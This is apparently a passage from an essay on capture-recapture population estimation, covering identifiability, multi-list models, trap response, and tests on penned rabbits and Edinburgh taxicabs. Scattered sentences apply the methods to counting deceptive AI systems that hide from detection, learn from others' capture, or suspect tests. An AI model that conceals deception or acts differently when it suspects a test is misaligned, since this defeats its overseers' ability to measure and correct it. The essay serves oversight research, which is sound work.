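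Link expected the objection that nobody would fit such an odd curve. He replied that if the true distribution had that shape, an analyst would have good reason to assume the uniform one instead and would never discover the mistake.

### Assuming a family of distributions

One reply is that analysts do not consider every possible distribution of catchability. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, proved that two distributions can produce the same data only if their first *t* moments are proportional. In many common families, no two distributions meet that condition. If catchability is known to follow a beta distribution, three occasions are enough to identify *N*. If the population is known to consist of at most *m* uniform groups, the study needs at least 2*m* occasions. An analyst who knows the family can then calculate a single estimate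 with an ordinary confidence interval.

In a published response, Link accepted the theorem but found it "not very reassuring", because the data cannot show which family is the right one. He gave an exact example with four occasions. In one population, three-quarters of the individuals have a catchability of 0.25 and the rest have 0.75. In the other, catchability follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2, whose first four moments are two-thirds of those in the first population. In both, the numbers of individuals caught once, twice, three times and four times are in the ratio 28:18:12:7. If the study caught 650 individuals, the estimated population is 853 under the two-group model and 1,280 under the beta model, so the estimated number missed is 203 or 630. Criteria that reward a better fit cannot choose between the models, since both fit equally well.

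Methods that specify no distribution, such as the jackknife, do not help either. Link pointed out that the series in 1/*t* on which the jackknife relies does not hold for populations made up of a few uniform groups, and holds for beta distributions only when their first parameter is a whole number. When there are many occasions, the jackknife in effect draws a polynomial curve through *f*₁, *f*₂ and the next few frequencies and extends it back to zero. That may be a reasonable guess, but it is still an assumption about the individuals nobody caught, and few users would recognise it. Link preferred openly stated assumptions, even if they are easy to attack.

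Analysts must therefore learn the distribution of capture probabilities from something other than the capture histories. Link advised them to find out what makes some individuals harder to catch and include it in the model. Like grouping, this removes only the differences that the recorded characteristics explain.

### A lower limit without an upper one

Link concluded that, without strong assumptions, the observed frequencies contain essentially no information about *f*₀. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, called this over-pessimistic. The frequencies set a lower limit on the population size, and Chao's lower bound is the best-known version. The sharpest limit is the smallest population consistent with the data under some distribution of catchability. For the 650 individuals in Link's example, this limit is 853, which is also the two-group estimate. An investigator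 could report a population of at least 853, allowing for chance error, without choosing between the models.

There is no corresponding upper limit. Mao illustrated this with an epidemiological data set in which 187 people appeared once, 56 twice and 28 three times. He fitted two-group models that matched all three numbers exactly. When the harder group had a catchability of 0.23, the estimated number of people missed was 209. The estimate rose to 234 at a catchability of 0.21, 263 at 0.19 and 297 at 0.17.

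The usual calculation uses only the proportions among the individuals caught. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that also using the total number caught makes the model's parameters formally identifiable. But the estimate of the undetected share still converges to the sharpest lower bound, so it is too low whenever the true share is above that bound.

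### Several lists and the missing cell

The same gap appears when the occasions are lists that may depend on one another. Three lists allow eight capture histories, but investigators can count only seven, because they never see the people on no list. Analysts usually estimate the missing count with a log-linear model, which writes the logarithm of the expected count for each history as a sum of terms. The model has one base term, one term for each list, one for each pair of lists and one for all three together. That makes eight unknown terms and only seven counts, so the analyst must fix one term by assumption. The convention is to set the term for all three lists, called the highest-order interaction, to zero.

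The meaning of this assumption depends on the number of lists. With two lists, it means that the odds of being on the first (the chance of being on it divided by the chance of not being on it) are the same whether or not someone is on the second. The lists are then independent, which gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

With three lists, the assumption concerns the odds ratio between the first two: the odds of being on the first list for people on the second, divided by the same odds for people not on the second. An odds ratio above one means that the lists tend to contain the same people. The model allows any such overlap, but assumes that the odds ratio is the same among people on the third list as among people missing from it. If *n*₁₀₀ is the number of people on the first list only, *n*₁₁₀ the number on the first and second only, and so on, the number on no list is then

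*n*₀₀₀ = (*n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁ × *n*₁₁₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁)

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) uses data on people who inject drugs in Brussels. A field study, drug treatment centres and a crisis shelter together recorded 306 people. Of these, 89, 103 and 21 were on one list only, 24, 29 and 13 were on two, and 27 were on all three. The formula gives 574 people on no list, for a total of 880. If the odds ratio between two of the lists were instead twice as high among people missing from the third as among people on it, the number on no list would double to 1,149, while all seven counts would stay the same.

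Analysts often set some of the pair terms to zero as well, which makes the estimate more precise if those terms are zero. In the Brussels data, such models gave totals from 370 to 688. Analysts can test these extra restrictions because they affect how well the model fits the seven counts. Setting the highest-order interaction to zero does not affect the fit, so a good fit does not support that assumption about the eighth cell.

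Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argued that analysts routinely confuse these two kinds of assumption. They call the untestable one the identifying assumption because it links the observed cells to the missing one. Models of individual differences in catchability also need an identifying assumption, since those differences also appear as dependence between lists. According to *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), assuming a single equation of this kind is enough to determine the share of the population on at least one list.

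Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues showed how the estimate depends on the assumption chosen, using four lists that together named 4,400 civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Assuming no highest-order interaction among the lists, they estimated that 16,941 had been killed, with a 95 per cent interval from 5,304 to 28,579. With four lists, this assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and they thought its plausibility very hard to judge.

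They instead assumed that two of the lists, compiled from refugee interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent of each other. Neither organisation had tried to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to another project, and both had interviewed in similar areas. The lists had 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 in common, which gives an estimate of 1,528 × 685 / 108, or 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308. This argument is much easier to check, but it is still open to doubt. Human Rights Watch chose some areas because of reports of abuses, which could have made the lists overlap more than independent ones would. If the odds of being on the Bar Association's list were 0.7 times as high for people missing from the Human Rights Watch list as for people on it, the estimate would be 12,942.

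Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues concluded that no assumption can serve as a default, and that analysts who cannot justify an assumption for their data should publish no estimate. The same rule would apply to lists kept by software, such as the incomplete logs of AI agents' actions in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026).

### Counting only the observable population

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, proposed limiting the estimate to individuals whose chance of being caught at least once during the study is above a threshold, α. If α is 0.05, the estimate covers everyone with more than a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the data.

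The reason is that the hardest individuals to catch can make the error in an estimate of the whole population enormous. Let *q* be an individual's chance of being caught at least once. Suppose that the investigator somehow knew *q* for everyone caught, and counted each of them as 1/*q* individuals. The expected squared error in the estimated total would be

*N* × (average of 1/*q* − 1)

An individual with a *q* of 0.5 adds 1 to the expected squared error, and one with a *q* of 0.001 adds 999. If *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 1/*q* is infinite, and so is the expected squared error. With a threshold of α, each individual counted adds at most 1/α − 1. For 1,000 observable individuals and an α of 0.05, the typical error is at most about 138.

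Johndrow and colleagues tested the idea on simulated populations of 2,000 individuals and four lists. They fitted three standard models, each assuming a particular shape for the differences between individuals, to data from three kinds of population. In six of the nine combinations, the 95 per cent interval never contained the true total. Coverage came close to 95 per cent only when the model's assumed shape matched the population's. A more flexible model, which assumed no particular shape, produced intervals that almost always contained the true total, but its typical error was 797. When the same model estimated only the number of individuals with more than a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the typical error fell to 201.

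The threshold limits the error, but the data still cannot determine the size of the smaller population. The error formula requires *q* for everyone caught, which in practice investigators have to infer from the capture histories. In Link's first example, every animal has at least a 5 per cent chance of being caught, so a 5 per cent threshold would exclude none of them, and the data would still fit both 115 and 122 animals.

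An ecologist may be content with a count of observable animals, particularly if the others are few. Counting only observable deceivers is a more serious limitation, because it leaves out the best hiders. A stable count could mean that nothing had changed, or that new deceivers were all hiding well enough to fall below the threshold.

### Weaker assumptions about the unseen

Another option for an investigator who needs the whole population is to assume less about the people on no list. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, noted that the identifying assumption need only hold for some of the lists, among people who are on none of the other lists and share the same recorded characteristics. In the simplest version, two lists must be independent within that group. The investigator sets aside everyone on the other lists, applies the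 two-list formula to the people who remain, and adds back those set aside.

They applied this to killings and disappearances in Peru between 1980 and 2000, for which seven lists named 24,692 victims. The conventional approach merges five of the lists into one and assumes no highest-order interaction among the resulting three lists. Its estimates were unstable because some combinations of lists were very rare for some kinds of victim, and the formula divides by the estimated probabilities of those combinations. Without a minimum value for those probabilities, the estimate was 30.7 million deaths, more than the population of Peru in 1980. Setting the minimum at 1 per cent gave 121,733 deaths, 4 per cent gave 69,970 and 10 per cent gave 52,215.

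The new method used the two largest lists and only the victims missing from the other five. With a minimum of 1 per cent, it gave an estimate of 67,177 victims (95 per cent interval 50,287 to 84,067), and larger minimums gave about 68,000. Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, had earlier assumed that two lists were independent among all victims with the same recorded characteristics, and estimated about 69,000 for Peru. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm either assumption, because the estimates use much of the same data and similar reasoning about the same lists.

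The two assumptions can also give different estimates. In the Kosovo data, 306 people were only on the Human Rights Watch list, 845 were only on the Bar Association's, and 31 were on both but on neither of the other two. If those two lists were independent among people missing from the others, 306 × 845 / 31 = 8,341 people would be on no list, for a total of 12,741 deaths. The same table therefore gives 9,691, 12,741 or 16,941 deaths, depending on what the analyst assumes about the people nobody recorded.

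An investigator who cannot defend any one assumption can set limits on the dependence between lists and report a range. For Brussels, Sun and colleagues estimated 429 to 561 people when they assumed that the odds ratio for each pair of lists lay between 1 and 3, and 436 to 1,310 when they allowed it to reach 10.

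## What theory says when capture changes behaviour

The corrections for differences in catchability assume that capture doesn't change how easy an individual is to catch. But many animals become trap-shy or trap-happy after being caught.

The simplest model of a behavioural response to capture is Mb. Every individual has the same chance, *p*, of a first capture on any occasion. After its first capture, it has a chance *c* of recapture on each later occasion. Individuals are trap-shy if *c* is smaller than *p* and trap-happy if *c* is larger.

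### The direction of the error

With two occasions, the first catches *Np* individuals. The second catches *Npc* of these again, along with *N*(1 − *p*)*p* new ones. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate therefore tends to

*Np* × (*Npc* + *N*(1 − *p*)*p*) / *Npc* = *N*[*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*c*]

The estimate is, in effect, the number of individuals in the first catch plus *p*/*c* times the number not in it. In a population of 1,000 with *p* = 0.2, the first catch contains 200 individuals. If capture makes them trap-shy and *c* is 0.05, the estimate is 200 + 4 × 800 = 3,400. The table shows the estimate for other values of *c*.

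| Recapture probability, *c* | Recaptures | New captures on the second occasion | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 160 | 3,400 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 160 | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 160 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 160 | 520 |
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 360 |

Trap-shyness inflates the estimate and trap-happiness deflates it. Trap-happiness cannot push the estimate below the number of different individuals caught, here 360, but under trap-shyness the estimate grows without bound as *c* approaches zero.

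Adding capture occasions does not remove the bias. Otis and colleagues simulated five occasions with a population of 100 and a first-capture probability (*p*) of 0.2. They applied the estimator for model Mt, which extends the Lincoln-Petersen method to several occasions. The estimates averaged 299 when the recapture probability (*c*) was 0.05 and 72 when it was 0.5.

Trap-shyness can also push Chao's lower bound far above the true population size. In the population of 1,000 with a *c* of 0.05, five occasions would on average catch 595 individuals exactly once and 73 exactly twice, giving a lower bound of about 3,090.

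The errors go in the same directions in open populations, where animals are born, die, arrive and leave during the study. Nichols, Hines and Pollock, in *Effects of Permanent Trap Response in Capture Probability*, tested the Jolly-Seber model, the standard model for such populations, assuming about 500 animals, ten sampling periods and a survival rate of 0.8 between periods. The population estimates were on average 182 per cent too high when catchability was 0.2 for unmarked animals and 0.05 for marked ones. They were on average 28 per cent too low when catchability was still 0.2 for unmarked animals but 0.35 for marked ones.

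The error was smaller when catchability was high. When unmarked animals had a catchability of 0.8 and marked ones 0.65, the same difference of 0.15 produced an average error of only 6 per cent. Rapid turnover made the error larger, because newcomers have no marks and the estimate then depends more on the marked share of each catch. Survival estimates were unbiased because they use only marked animals.

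Nichols and colleagues also found that trap-happiness makes population estimates more precise and trap-shyness makes them less precise. When animals are trap-happy, the estimate is therefore too low and has a small standard error.

### The removal estimate

An investigator who knows that capture changes behaviour can ignore the recaptures. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the numbers of first captures on the two occasions. Under Mb, *u*₁ is about *Np* and *u*₂ about *N*(1 − *p*)*p*, so *u*₂ / *u*₁ is about 1 − *p*. The fall in first captures thus reveals the catchability, and dividing *u*₁ by that catchability gives the removal estimate:

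*N* = *u*₁² / (*u*₁ − *u*₂)

In the example, first captures fall by a fifth, from 200 to 160, so the catchability is 0.2. The estimate is therefore 200 / 0.2, or 1,000, whatever the value of *c*.

Pollock (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Models*, explains the method with a straight line. If *M* individuals in a population of *N* are marked and each individual has probability *p* of being caught, the next occasion should yield *p*(*N* − *M*) new captures. Plotted against *M*, new captures fall in a straight line and reach zero when *M* equals *N*. In the example, they fall from 200 to 160 as *M* rises from zero to 200, so the line reaches zero at 1,000. With more than two occasions, an investigator can fit the line to all the points or use maximum likelihood, which Pollock found usually gives a similar answer.

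The recaptures help estimate *c* but do not affect the estimate of *N*, because they depend only on *c* and the number of marked individuals, which the investigator already knows. It therefore would not matter if catchability changed again after a second or third capture. For the same reason, the method works when the investigator removes each captured individual. Fisheries scientists use it this way, and it would suit a count of dishonest employees whose employer dismisses each one it catches.

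Discarding the recaptures makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 individuals and a constant catchability of 0.2, the standard error is about 126 for the Lincoln-Petersen estimate and about 379 for the removal estimate. The removal estimate depends on the small difference between the numbers of new individuals caught on the two occasions, both of which vary by chance. If the second occasion happened to catch 170 new individuals instead of 160, the estimate would rise to 1,333. If it caught at least as many as the first, there would be no decline from which to calculate an estimate. That would happen by chance in about one study in fifty.

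Otis and colleagues found that the estimator performs well over several occasions if *p* is at least 0.2. At 0.1 or below, a substantial share of their simulated studies failed because first captures did not decline enough. In one set of 200 studies, with a population of 100 and a *p* of 0.1, only 161 gave an estimate, and those estimates averaged 82. The estimator tends to give very high estimates when it is close to failing, but many of the studies that would have given them failed outright and so were missing from the average.

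### First captures when individuals differ

The removal estimate also assumes that everyone is equally easy to catch before the first capture. In the running example of 200 easy and 800 hard individuals, the first occasion yields 140 individuals and the second yields 88 new ones. The estimate is therefore 140² / (140 − 88), or 377, the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

The two estimates match when capture does not change behaviour and the two occasions are equally effective, because both occasions then catch the same total number on average. New captures on the second occasion fall short of the first catch by the number of recaptures, which makes the two formulas the same. Heterogeneity therefore biases both by the same factor. Both estimates would be too low, though an investigator might see their agreement as confirmation.

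The error occurs because the easily caught individuals leave the unmarked group first. They make up a fifth of the population at the start but only 100 of the 860 individuals still unmarked after the first occasion. First captures fall by 37 per cent, mostly because fewer easily caught individuals remain unmarked. The method takes that fall as the catchability of the whole population, giving 0.37 when the true average is 0.14.

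With five occasions, the removal estimate for the running example rises to 458, still less than half the true number. Otis and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a simulated population of 400, in which half had a catchability of 0.05, a quarter 0.15 and a quarter 0.5. The average estimate was 258.

### Errors that cancel

Heterogeneity lowers the Lincoln-Petersen estimate and trap-shyness raises it, so when a population has both, the estimate can be too low, too high or correct. Suppose that in the running example, capture reduces each caught individual's catchability to the same fraction of its original value. The first catch is still 140 and the second still includes 88 new individuals, but there are fewer recaptures.

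| Catchability after capture, as a share of its original value | Recaptures | Lincoln-Petersen estimate | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52 | 377 | 377 |
| 50% | 26 | 614 | 377 |
| 28% | 14 | 1,000 | 377 |
| 10% | 5 | 2,509 | 377 |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate equals the true number at about 28 per cent, even though individuals differ tenfold in catchability and capture makes them much more cautious. At that value, the second occasion catches marked and unmarked individuals at the same average rate, about 0.10. The two-occasion estimate requires only that these two rates be equal, and here they are equal because two violations of the assumptions happen to offset each other.

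The investigator could not detect this from the data. The removal estimate, which trap-shyness does not affect, would be 377, so switching to the method designed for trap-shy individuals would replace a correct answer with one that is far too low. When a population contains both good hiders and quick learners, the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on the size of each effect.

### Learning without being caught

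Model Mb assumes that individuals learn only from their own capture. They might also learn by seeing or hearing about the capture of others. Suppose that the first occasion alerts everyone in a population of 1,000, and that catchability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 for marked and unmarked individuals alike. The second occasion catches 20 of the 200 marked individuals and 80 of the 800 unmarked ones. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 200 × 100 / 20, or 1,000, which is correct. But first captures have fallen from 200 to 80, so the removal estimate is 200² / (200 − 80), or about 333.

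The removal method remains valid however marked individuals change their behaviour, as long as unmarked individuals do not change theirs. The Lincoln-Petersen method remains valid if a change affects everyone equally. An analysis therefore needs to distinguish avoidance that follows an individual's own capture, avoidance that follows someone else's capture, and avoidance that exists before any capture.

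| When avoidance begins | Example, with 1,000 individuals | Lincoln-Petersen estimate | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one's own capture | *p* is 0.2, falling to 0.05 for marked individuals | 3,400 | 1,000 |
| After another's capture | *p* is 0.2, falling to 0.1 for everyone | 1,000 | 333 |
| Before any capture | *p* is 0.2 for half the population and 0.02 for the other half | 599 | 599 |

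If only some individuals avoid capture before anyone has been caught, their avoidance is a form of heterogeneity. If all are equally wary from the start, neither estimate is biased.

Research on fish provides examples of all three. Carp became harder to catch as fishing continued, and the time until their first capture grew longer, which Klefoth et al. (2013) interpreted as learned hook avoidance. The longer wait might mean that uncaught carp were learning from the others, but it would also occur if the least cautious fish were caught first. Klefoth, Skov and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of vulnerability to hook‐and‐line fishing*, studied boldness in young carp as a basis for such differences. Star-Oddi's *Observing Hooking of Other Fish Does not Result in Avoidance* describes an experiment in four ponds, using the company's heart-rate loggers, in which rainbow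 trout learned from their own capture but not from watching others. Seeing another fish hooked did affect their heart rate.

AI systems could in principle show all three patterns. A model could be retrained after a capture, other models could be trained on reports of that capture, and a model could suspect a test from the start.

Data from two capture occasions cannot show whether everyone has become more cautious or only those who were caught. Suppose the first occasion catches 200 individuals and the second catches 80 new ones and 20 recaptures. These counts fit a population of 1,000 in which everyone has become more cautious equally as well as a population of 333 in which only the captured individuals have, with a first-capture probability *p* of 0.6 and a recapture probability *c* of 0.1.

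Several kinds of learning can also occur together. If the probability of capture in the population of 1,000 falls from 0.2 to 0.05 for marked individuals and to 0.1 for unmarked ones, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 1,800 and the removal estimate is 333. The true number lies between the two here, but an investigator could not rely on that. Both estimates are too low when some individuals avoid capture from the start and nobody learns.

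### Behaviour combined with time

Model Mtb allows catchability to change after capture and to vary by occasion, so it covers deceivers who learn from their own capture and from others'. With *t* occasions, it has 2*t* unknowns: the population size, a first-capture probability for each occasion and a recapture probability for each occasion after the first. The data provide only 2*t* − 1 independent numbers, which are the new captures on each occasion and the recaptures on each occasion after the first. Each extra occasion adds two unknowns and two numbers, so adding occasions doesn't remove the shortfall. Otis and colleagues therefore offered no estimator for this model.

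An extra assumption can make it possible to calculate *N*. For instance, if capture multiplies catchability by the same factor on every later occasion, three occasions are just enough. Chao, Chu and Hsu (2000), in *Capture–Recapture When Time and Behavioral Response Affect Capture Probabilities*, were among the statisticians who took up the model after Otis and colleagues had set it aside.

The estimate can be very sensitive to such an assumption. Take the population of 1,000 again, with a *p* of 0.2 on each of three occasions, and suppose that marked individuals have their catchability multiplied by 0.25 on the second occasion. If the factor is still 0.25 on the third, the method gives 1,000. If they relax slightly and the factor rises to 0.3, it gives 680. If they become slightly more wary and the factor falls to 0.2, the equations have no finite solution. Further occasions would let the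 analyst check whether the factor stays constant, but not if the analyst let it change freely, because there would again be one equation too few.

### Behaviour combined with heterogeneity

Model Mbh gives each individual its own *p* and its own *c*, so individuals may differ in how easily they are caught and how they react to capture. Otis and colleagues considered it one of the most realistic and useful of their eight models, since it has a usable estimator. Their generalised removal method again uses only first captures, but allows the average catchability of the unmarked individuals to fall as those easiest to catch are caught and marked.

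The method first tests whether a single catchability fits all the first captures. If the fit is poor, the analyst gives the first occasion its own catchability and fits a common value to the rest. If that also fails, the second occasion gets its own value, and so on. Most of the easily caught individuals are caught early, so catchability should vary less across the later occasions. At least the last few occasions must share a catchability, because otherwise the data could not determine *N*.

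In the running example with five occasions, separating the first occasion raises the estimate from 458 to 487. Separating the first two, the most the method allows, raises it to 523. Some easy-to-catch individuals are still unmarked by the last occasion. The test would often stop at 458 anyway, because the number of first captures declines almost as it would if everyone were equally easy to catch.

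In simulations by Otis and colleagues, the average estimates were between 3 and 15 per cent too low for all but one population. Half the animals in that population were essentially untrappable, and the average estimate was 247, when the true number was 400. The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. On average, an interval stated as 95 per cent contained the true number only about half the time. Pollock wrote more generally that no model can deal with animals whose catchability is so small that they are nearly "invisible".

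The method also needs every trapping occasion to be equally effective, because a drop in trapping effort looks like a shrinking supply of unmarked animals. Otis and colleagues applied it to simulated populations in which animals differed in catchability and conditions changed between occasions. For one population, all 100 simulated studies failed to produce an estimate. For two others, each with 400 animals, the average estimates were 273 and 489.

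Otis and colleagues considered Mtbh, which adds variation over time, the most realistic model for a closed population but useless for estimation. They thought an investigator who needed it should redesign the study, or even give up capture-recapture for another technique, rather than apply a simpler model known to be wrong.

Statisticians later produced estimates for such combinations. Pollock and a colleague published new estimators for Mbh in 1983, according to Chao. Pledger's finite mixture models provided what Ghosh and Norris describe as a unified theory for closed populations. *Probit models for capture–recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) combines variation over time, a response to capture and individual differences, and allows for mistakes in identifying the animals. These models require more assumptions about how the effects combine and how individuals vary, so Link's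 objection applies to them too.

### How often tests find the right model

Otis and colleagues used seven statistical tests to choose among the models. One tests for a response to capture by comparing M0 with Mb, and another tests for that response when individuals already differ in how easily they are caught. Most of the tests had low power, so they often missed real effects, and those for heterogeneity were particularly weak.

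The tests can also confuse one effect with another. If catchability is 0.4 before capture and 0.2 afterwards, the expected catch falls from 40 per cent of the population on the first occasion to 32 per cent on the second and 21 per cent on the seventh. A test for differences between occasions will tend to detect this decline, although only the animals' experience has changed. The response to capture also resembles heterogeneity, because after the first occasion the animals that have already been caught are harder to catch than the rest.

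Otis and colleagues combined the test results into a rule to help biologists choose a model. They tried it on simulated populations of 400 over seven capture occasions, with 200 studies for each model. The table shows how often the rule picked the true model at three levels of average catchability.

| True model | Average catchability about 0.35 | About 0.20 | About 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mb | 90% | 81% | 14% |
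| Mh | 93.5% | 66.5% | 18.5% |
| Mbh | 93% | 32% | 2% |
| Mtbh | 63% | 16.5% | 25.5% |

Choosing the wrong model did not always lead to a bad estimate. At a catchability of about 0.20, the rule selected Mb instead of the correct model, Mbh, in 58 per cent of studies, but the estimates in those studies averaged 388, close to the true 400.

At about 0.05, the mistakes were much more serious. When animals were trap-shy under Mb, the rule chose M0, the model with no variation at all, in 39.5 per cent of studies, and the average estimate in those studies was 3,230, eight times the true number. When Mbh was true, it chose M0 in 83 per cent of studies, with an average estimate of 270, which was a third too low. Pollock advised investigators to use what they know of the animals to narrow the choice of models before testing, for example by excluding every model with a trap response if the trapping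 method is unlikely to cause one.

More recent tests for open populations are better at detecting some responses to capture. In *Bias in estimation of adult survival and asymptotic population growth rate*, Fletcher, Lebreton and colleagues simulated ten-year studies that marked 50, 100 or 500 animals a year, with 2,000 simulations for each combination of catchabilities. One standard test, 2.CT, checks whether marked animals known to be alive in two successive years are more or less likely to be caught in the second if they were caught in the first. It had good power to detect a trap response, but another standard test, 3.SR, had very little.

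Both tests could miss moderate heterogeneity. When the population had two equal groups with catchabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the study marked 50 animals a year, each test detected the difference less than half the time. Fletcher and colleagues studied survival rates, where the resulting error was small, about 0.04 on a true rate of 0.9. Heterogeneity generally causes larger errors in estimates of population size.

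A positive result from 2.CT does not prove that animals are reacting to capture. A study of Hector's dolphins got a positive result even though its "captures" were only photographs. Fletcher and colleagues cautioned that the cause need not be a physical response.

The good result for 2.CT also applies to a response in which only a capture in the previous year affects an animal's behaviour. If the first capture makes an animal shy for good, a marked animal will be equally shy whether or not the investigator caught it last year, so the test cannot detect the shyness. Detecting it requires comparing marked with unmarked animals, but the standard tests for open populations use only marked ones. Nichols and colleagues could think of no obvious way to test for a permanent response with ordinary data from open populations. They suggested grouping the trapping into short bursts, such as five consecutive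 nights each month. The population is roughly closed during a burst, so an investigator can test whether first captures and recaptures occur at different rates.

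## Tests on animals and taxicabs

The simulations described so far used invented populations. A harder test uses a real population of known size, and few investigators have managed one. Otis and colleagues called this shortage unfortunate and worked through two such studies, one on rabbits and one on taxicabs.

### Penned rabbits

The wildlife biologists W. R. Edwards and L. L. Eberhardt published the rabbit test in 1967. They put 135 wild cottontails in a 40-acre enclosure, gave them four days to settle and set live traps on 18 consecutive nights. The traps caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once, 16 twice and 17 more often. The other 59 never entered a trap. With 142 captures in all, the average rabbit's catchability was just under 0.06 per night.

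Chao compared several methods' estimates for these data. The first two methods in the table extend the Lincoln-Petersen estimate to many occasions and assume that all rabbits are equally easy to catch.

| Method | Estimate (true number 135) | Implied number missed (true number 59) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabel | 96 | 20 | – |
| Schumacher-Eschmeyer | 97 | 21 | – |
| Geometric series, two versions | 136 and 164 | 60 and 88 | – |
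| Third-order jackknife | 159 | 83 | 116 to 202 |
| Interpolated jackknife | 142 | 66 | 112 to 172 |
| Chao's lower bound | 134 | 58 | 103 to 202 |

The equal-catchability methods accounted for only a third of the missing rabbits. Edwards and Eberhardt did better by assuming that the numbers caught once, twice, three times and so on fall by a constant ratio. Burnham and Overton's preferred figure of 142 is a compromise between two orders of the jackknife. Chao's estimate is almost exact, but its interval shows that this owes much to luck. If three of the 43 rabbits caught once had been caught twice, her formula would have given 118.

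Otis and colleagues also analysed the data with CAPTURE, their program for testing and fitting the eight models, and found the results disappointing. The program chose Mt, in which catchability varies only from night to night, and estimated the population at 76, the number of different rabbits caught, with an interval from 75 to 77. Solving the equation for Mt with the nightly catches gives about 96, so the program's calculation appears to have failed too. Its closure test suggested that rabbits had left the pen. Otis and colleagues attributed this result to a decline in catchability, since the traps caught rabbits 86 times in the first nine nights and only 56 times in the last nine.

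James Brady and Michael Pelton describe a similar test in *A Comparison of Some Census Techniques for the Cottontail Rabbit*. Two beagle clubs in Tennessee stocked their fenced grounds with 71 and 123 marked rabbits, and trapping began two weeks later. Three methods that assume every rabbit is equally likely to be caught gave estimates of 28 to 38 for the first group and 45 to 71 for the second. A method by Eberhardt, which assumes that many animals are caught once, fewer twice and so on, gave 69 and 121. Some rabbits had probably died before trapping began, so these last two estimates may be slightly too high.

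In both studies, every rabbit had been caught before it was put in the enclosure, so the known population could not include a cottontail that no trap could catch. The tests can therefore show how well a method handles rabbits that are hard to catch, but not how many uncatchable rabbits live in the wild.

### Edinburgh's taxicabs

A. D. Carothers published the taxicab test in 1973. Edinburgh had 420 cabs, and observers recorded the ones that passed on ten consecutive days. The first sighting of a cab counted as a capture and later sightings as recaptures. The observers moved to new places each day and varied the time of day in one scheme, and kept to fixed stations in the other.

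A first sighting should not change a taxicab's chance of being sighted again, and Otis and colleagues found no sign in the fixed-station data that it did. But cabs presumably differ in how many hours they work and which streets they use. A cab that spends all day near a busy observation point will be sighted far more often than one that works a few hours in the suburbs. Such differences are enough to violate the assumption of equal catchability.

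If all 420 cabs had been equally easy to see, the 475 sightings at fixed stations would have included about 294 different cabs, but the observers saw only 241. With moving observers, 500 sightings would have included about 302 but included 283. Changing the places and times removed much of the inequality, but not all of it.

The next table gives estimates from all ten days. The jackknife figures are from Otis and colleagues, and the others come from applying M0 and Chao's 1987 formula to their published sighting frequencies.

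| | Moving observers | Fixed stations |
|---|---|---|
| Different cabs seen | 283 | 241 |
| Equal catchability (M0) | 370 | 289 |
| Chao's lower bound | 407 | 322 |
| Jackknife | 471 | 365 |
| Jackknife's 95 per cent interval | 418 to 524 | 325 to 406 |

At fixed stations, the equal-catchability estimate is 31 per cent too low, but the data contain only weak evidence of unequal catchability. The test comparing M0, the equal-catchability model, with Mh, which allows for individual differences, had a p-value of 0.095, so an analyst using the customary threshold of 0.05 would have kept M0. Otis and colleagues chose Mh after considering all the tests together. They judged the jackknife's remaining error of 13 per cent acceptable by the standards of real studies.

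Chao used smaller portions of the data, with five occasions each, in which most of the cabs appeared only once. Across 14 such subsets, the jackknife estimates ran from 192 to 407, with an average of 285. All were too low, and only one of the intervals contained 420. Chao's estimates ran from 253 to 691 and averaged 399. The interval she recommended, which she calculated on a logarithmic scale, contained 420 in 13 of the 14 subsets. Five of them show the pattern:

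| Observers | Cabs seen once | Cabs seen twice | Jackknife (interval) | Chao (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 75 | 7 | 223 (182 to 264) | 484 (256 to 1,007) |
| Moving | 117 | 24 | 350 (297 to 403) | 430 (311 to 635) |
| Moving | 135 | 42 | 407 (350 to 464) | 404 (323 to 533) |
| Fixed | 78 | 5 | 233 (190 to 276) | 691 (323 to 1,626) |
| Fixed | 116 | 48 | 346 (307 to 385) | 312 (259 to 399) |

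Chao's intervals succeed largely because they are wide. The interval from 323 to 1,626 contains the true number but is too wide to be of much use in planning a taxi service. The only interval that missed the true number, in the last row, came from the subset with the most cabs seen twice, as expected from her simulations.

The geometric series worked well for the rabbits but did not noticeably reduce the bias for the taxicabs. Passing a test on one population shows only that a method suits that population's pattern of catchability, and investigators do not know which test population an uncounted one resembles.

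### Field records with no known total

Comparing estimates cannot show which is right when nobody knows the true number. In 1972, biologists near Fairbanks, Alaska, caught 68 snowshoe hares in six days with baited traps. Johndrow and colleagues note that several models that let hares differ in how easily they are caught fit these data about equally well. A two-group model gives a population of 76 and a logit-normal model gives 92, so the estimated number missed is 8 or 24. The biologists had also trapped for three days without bait, and they caught 74 different hares over the full nine days. If none had died or left, at least six hares had escaped the baited traps, which is compatible with both models.

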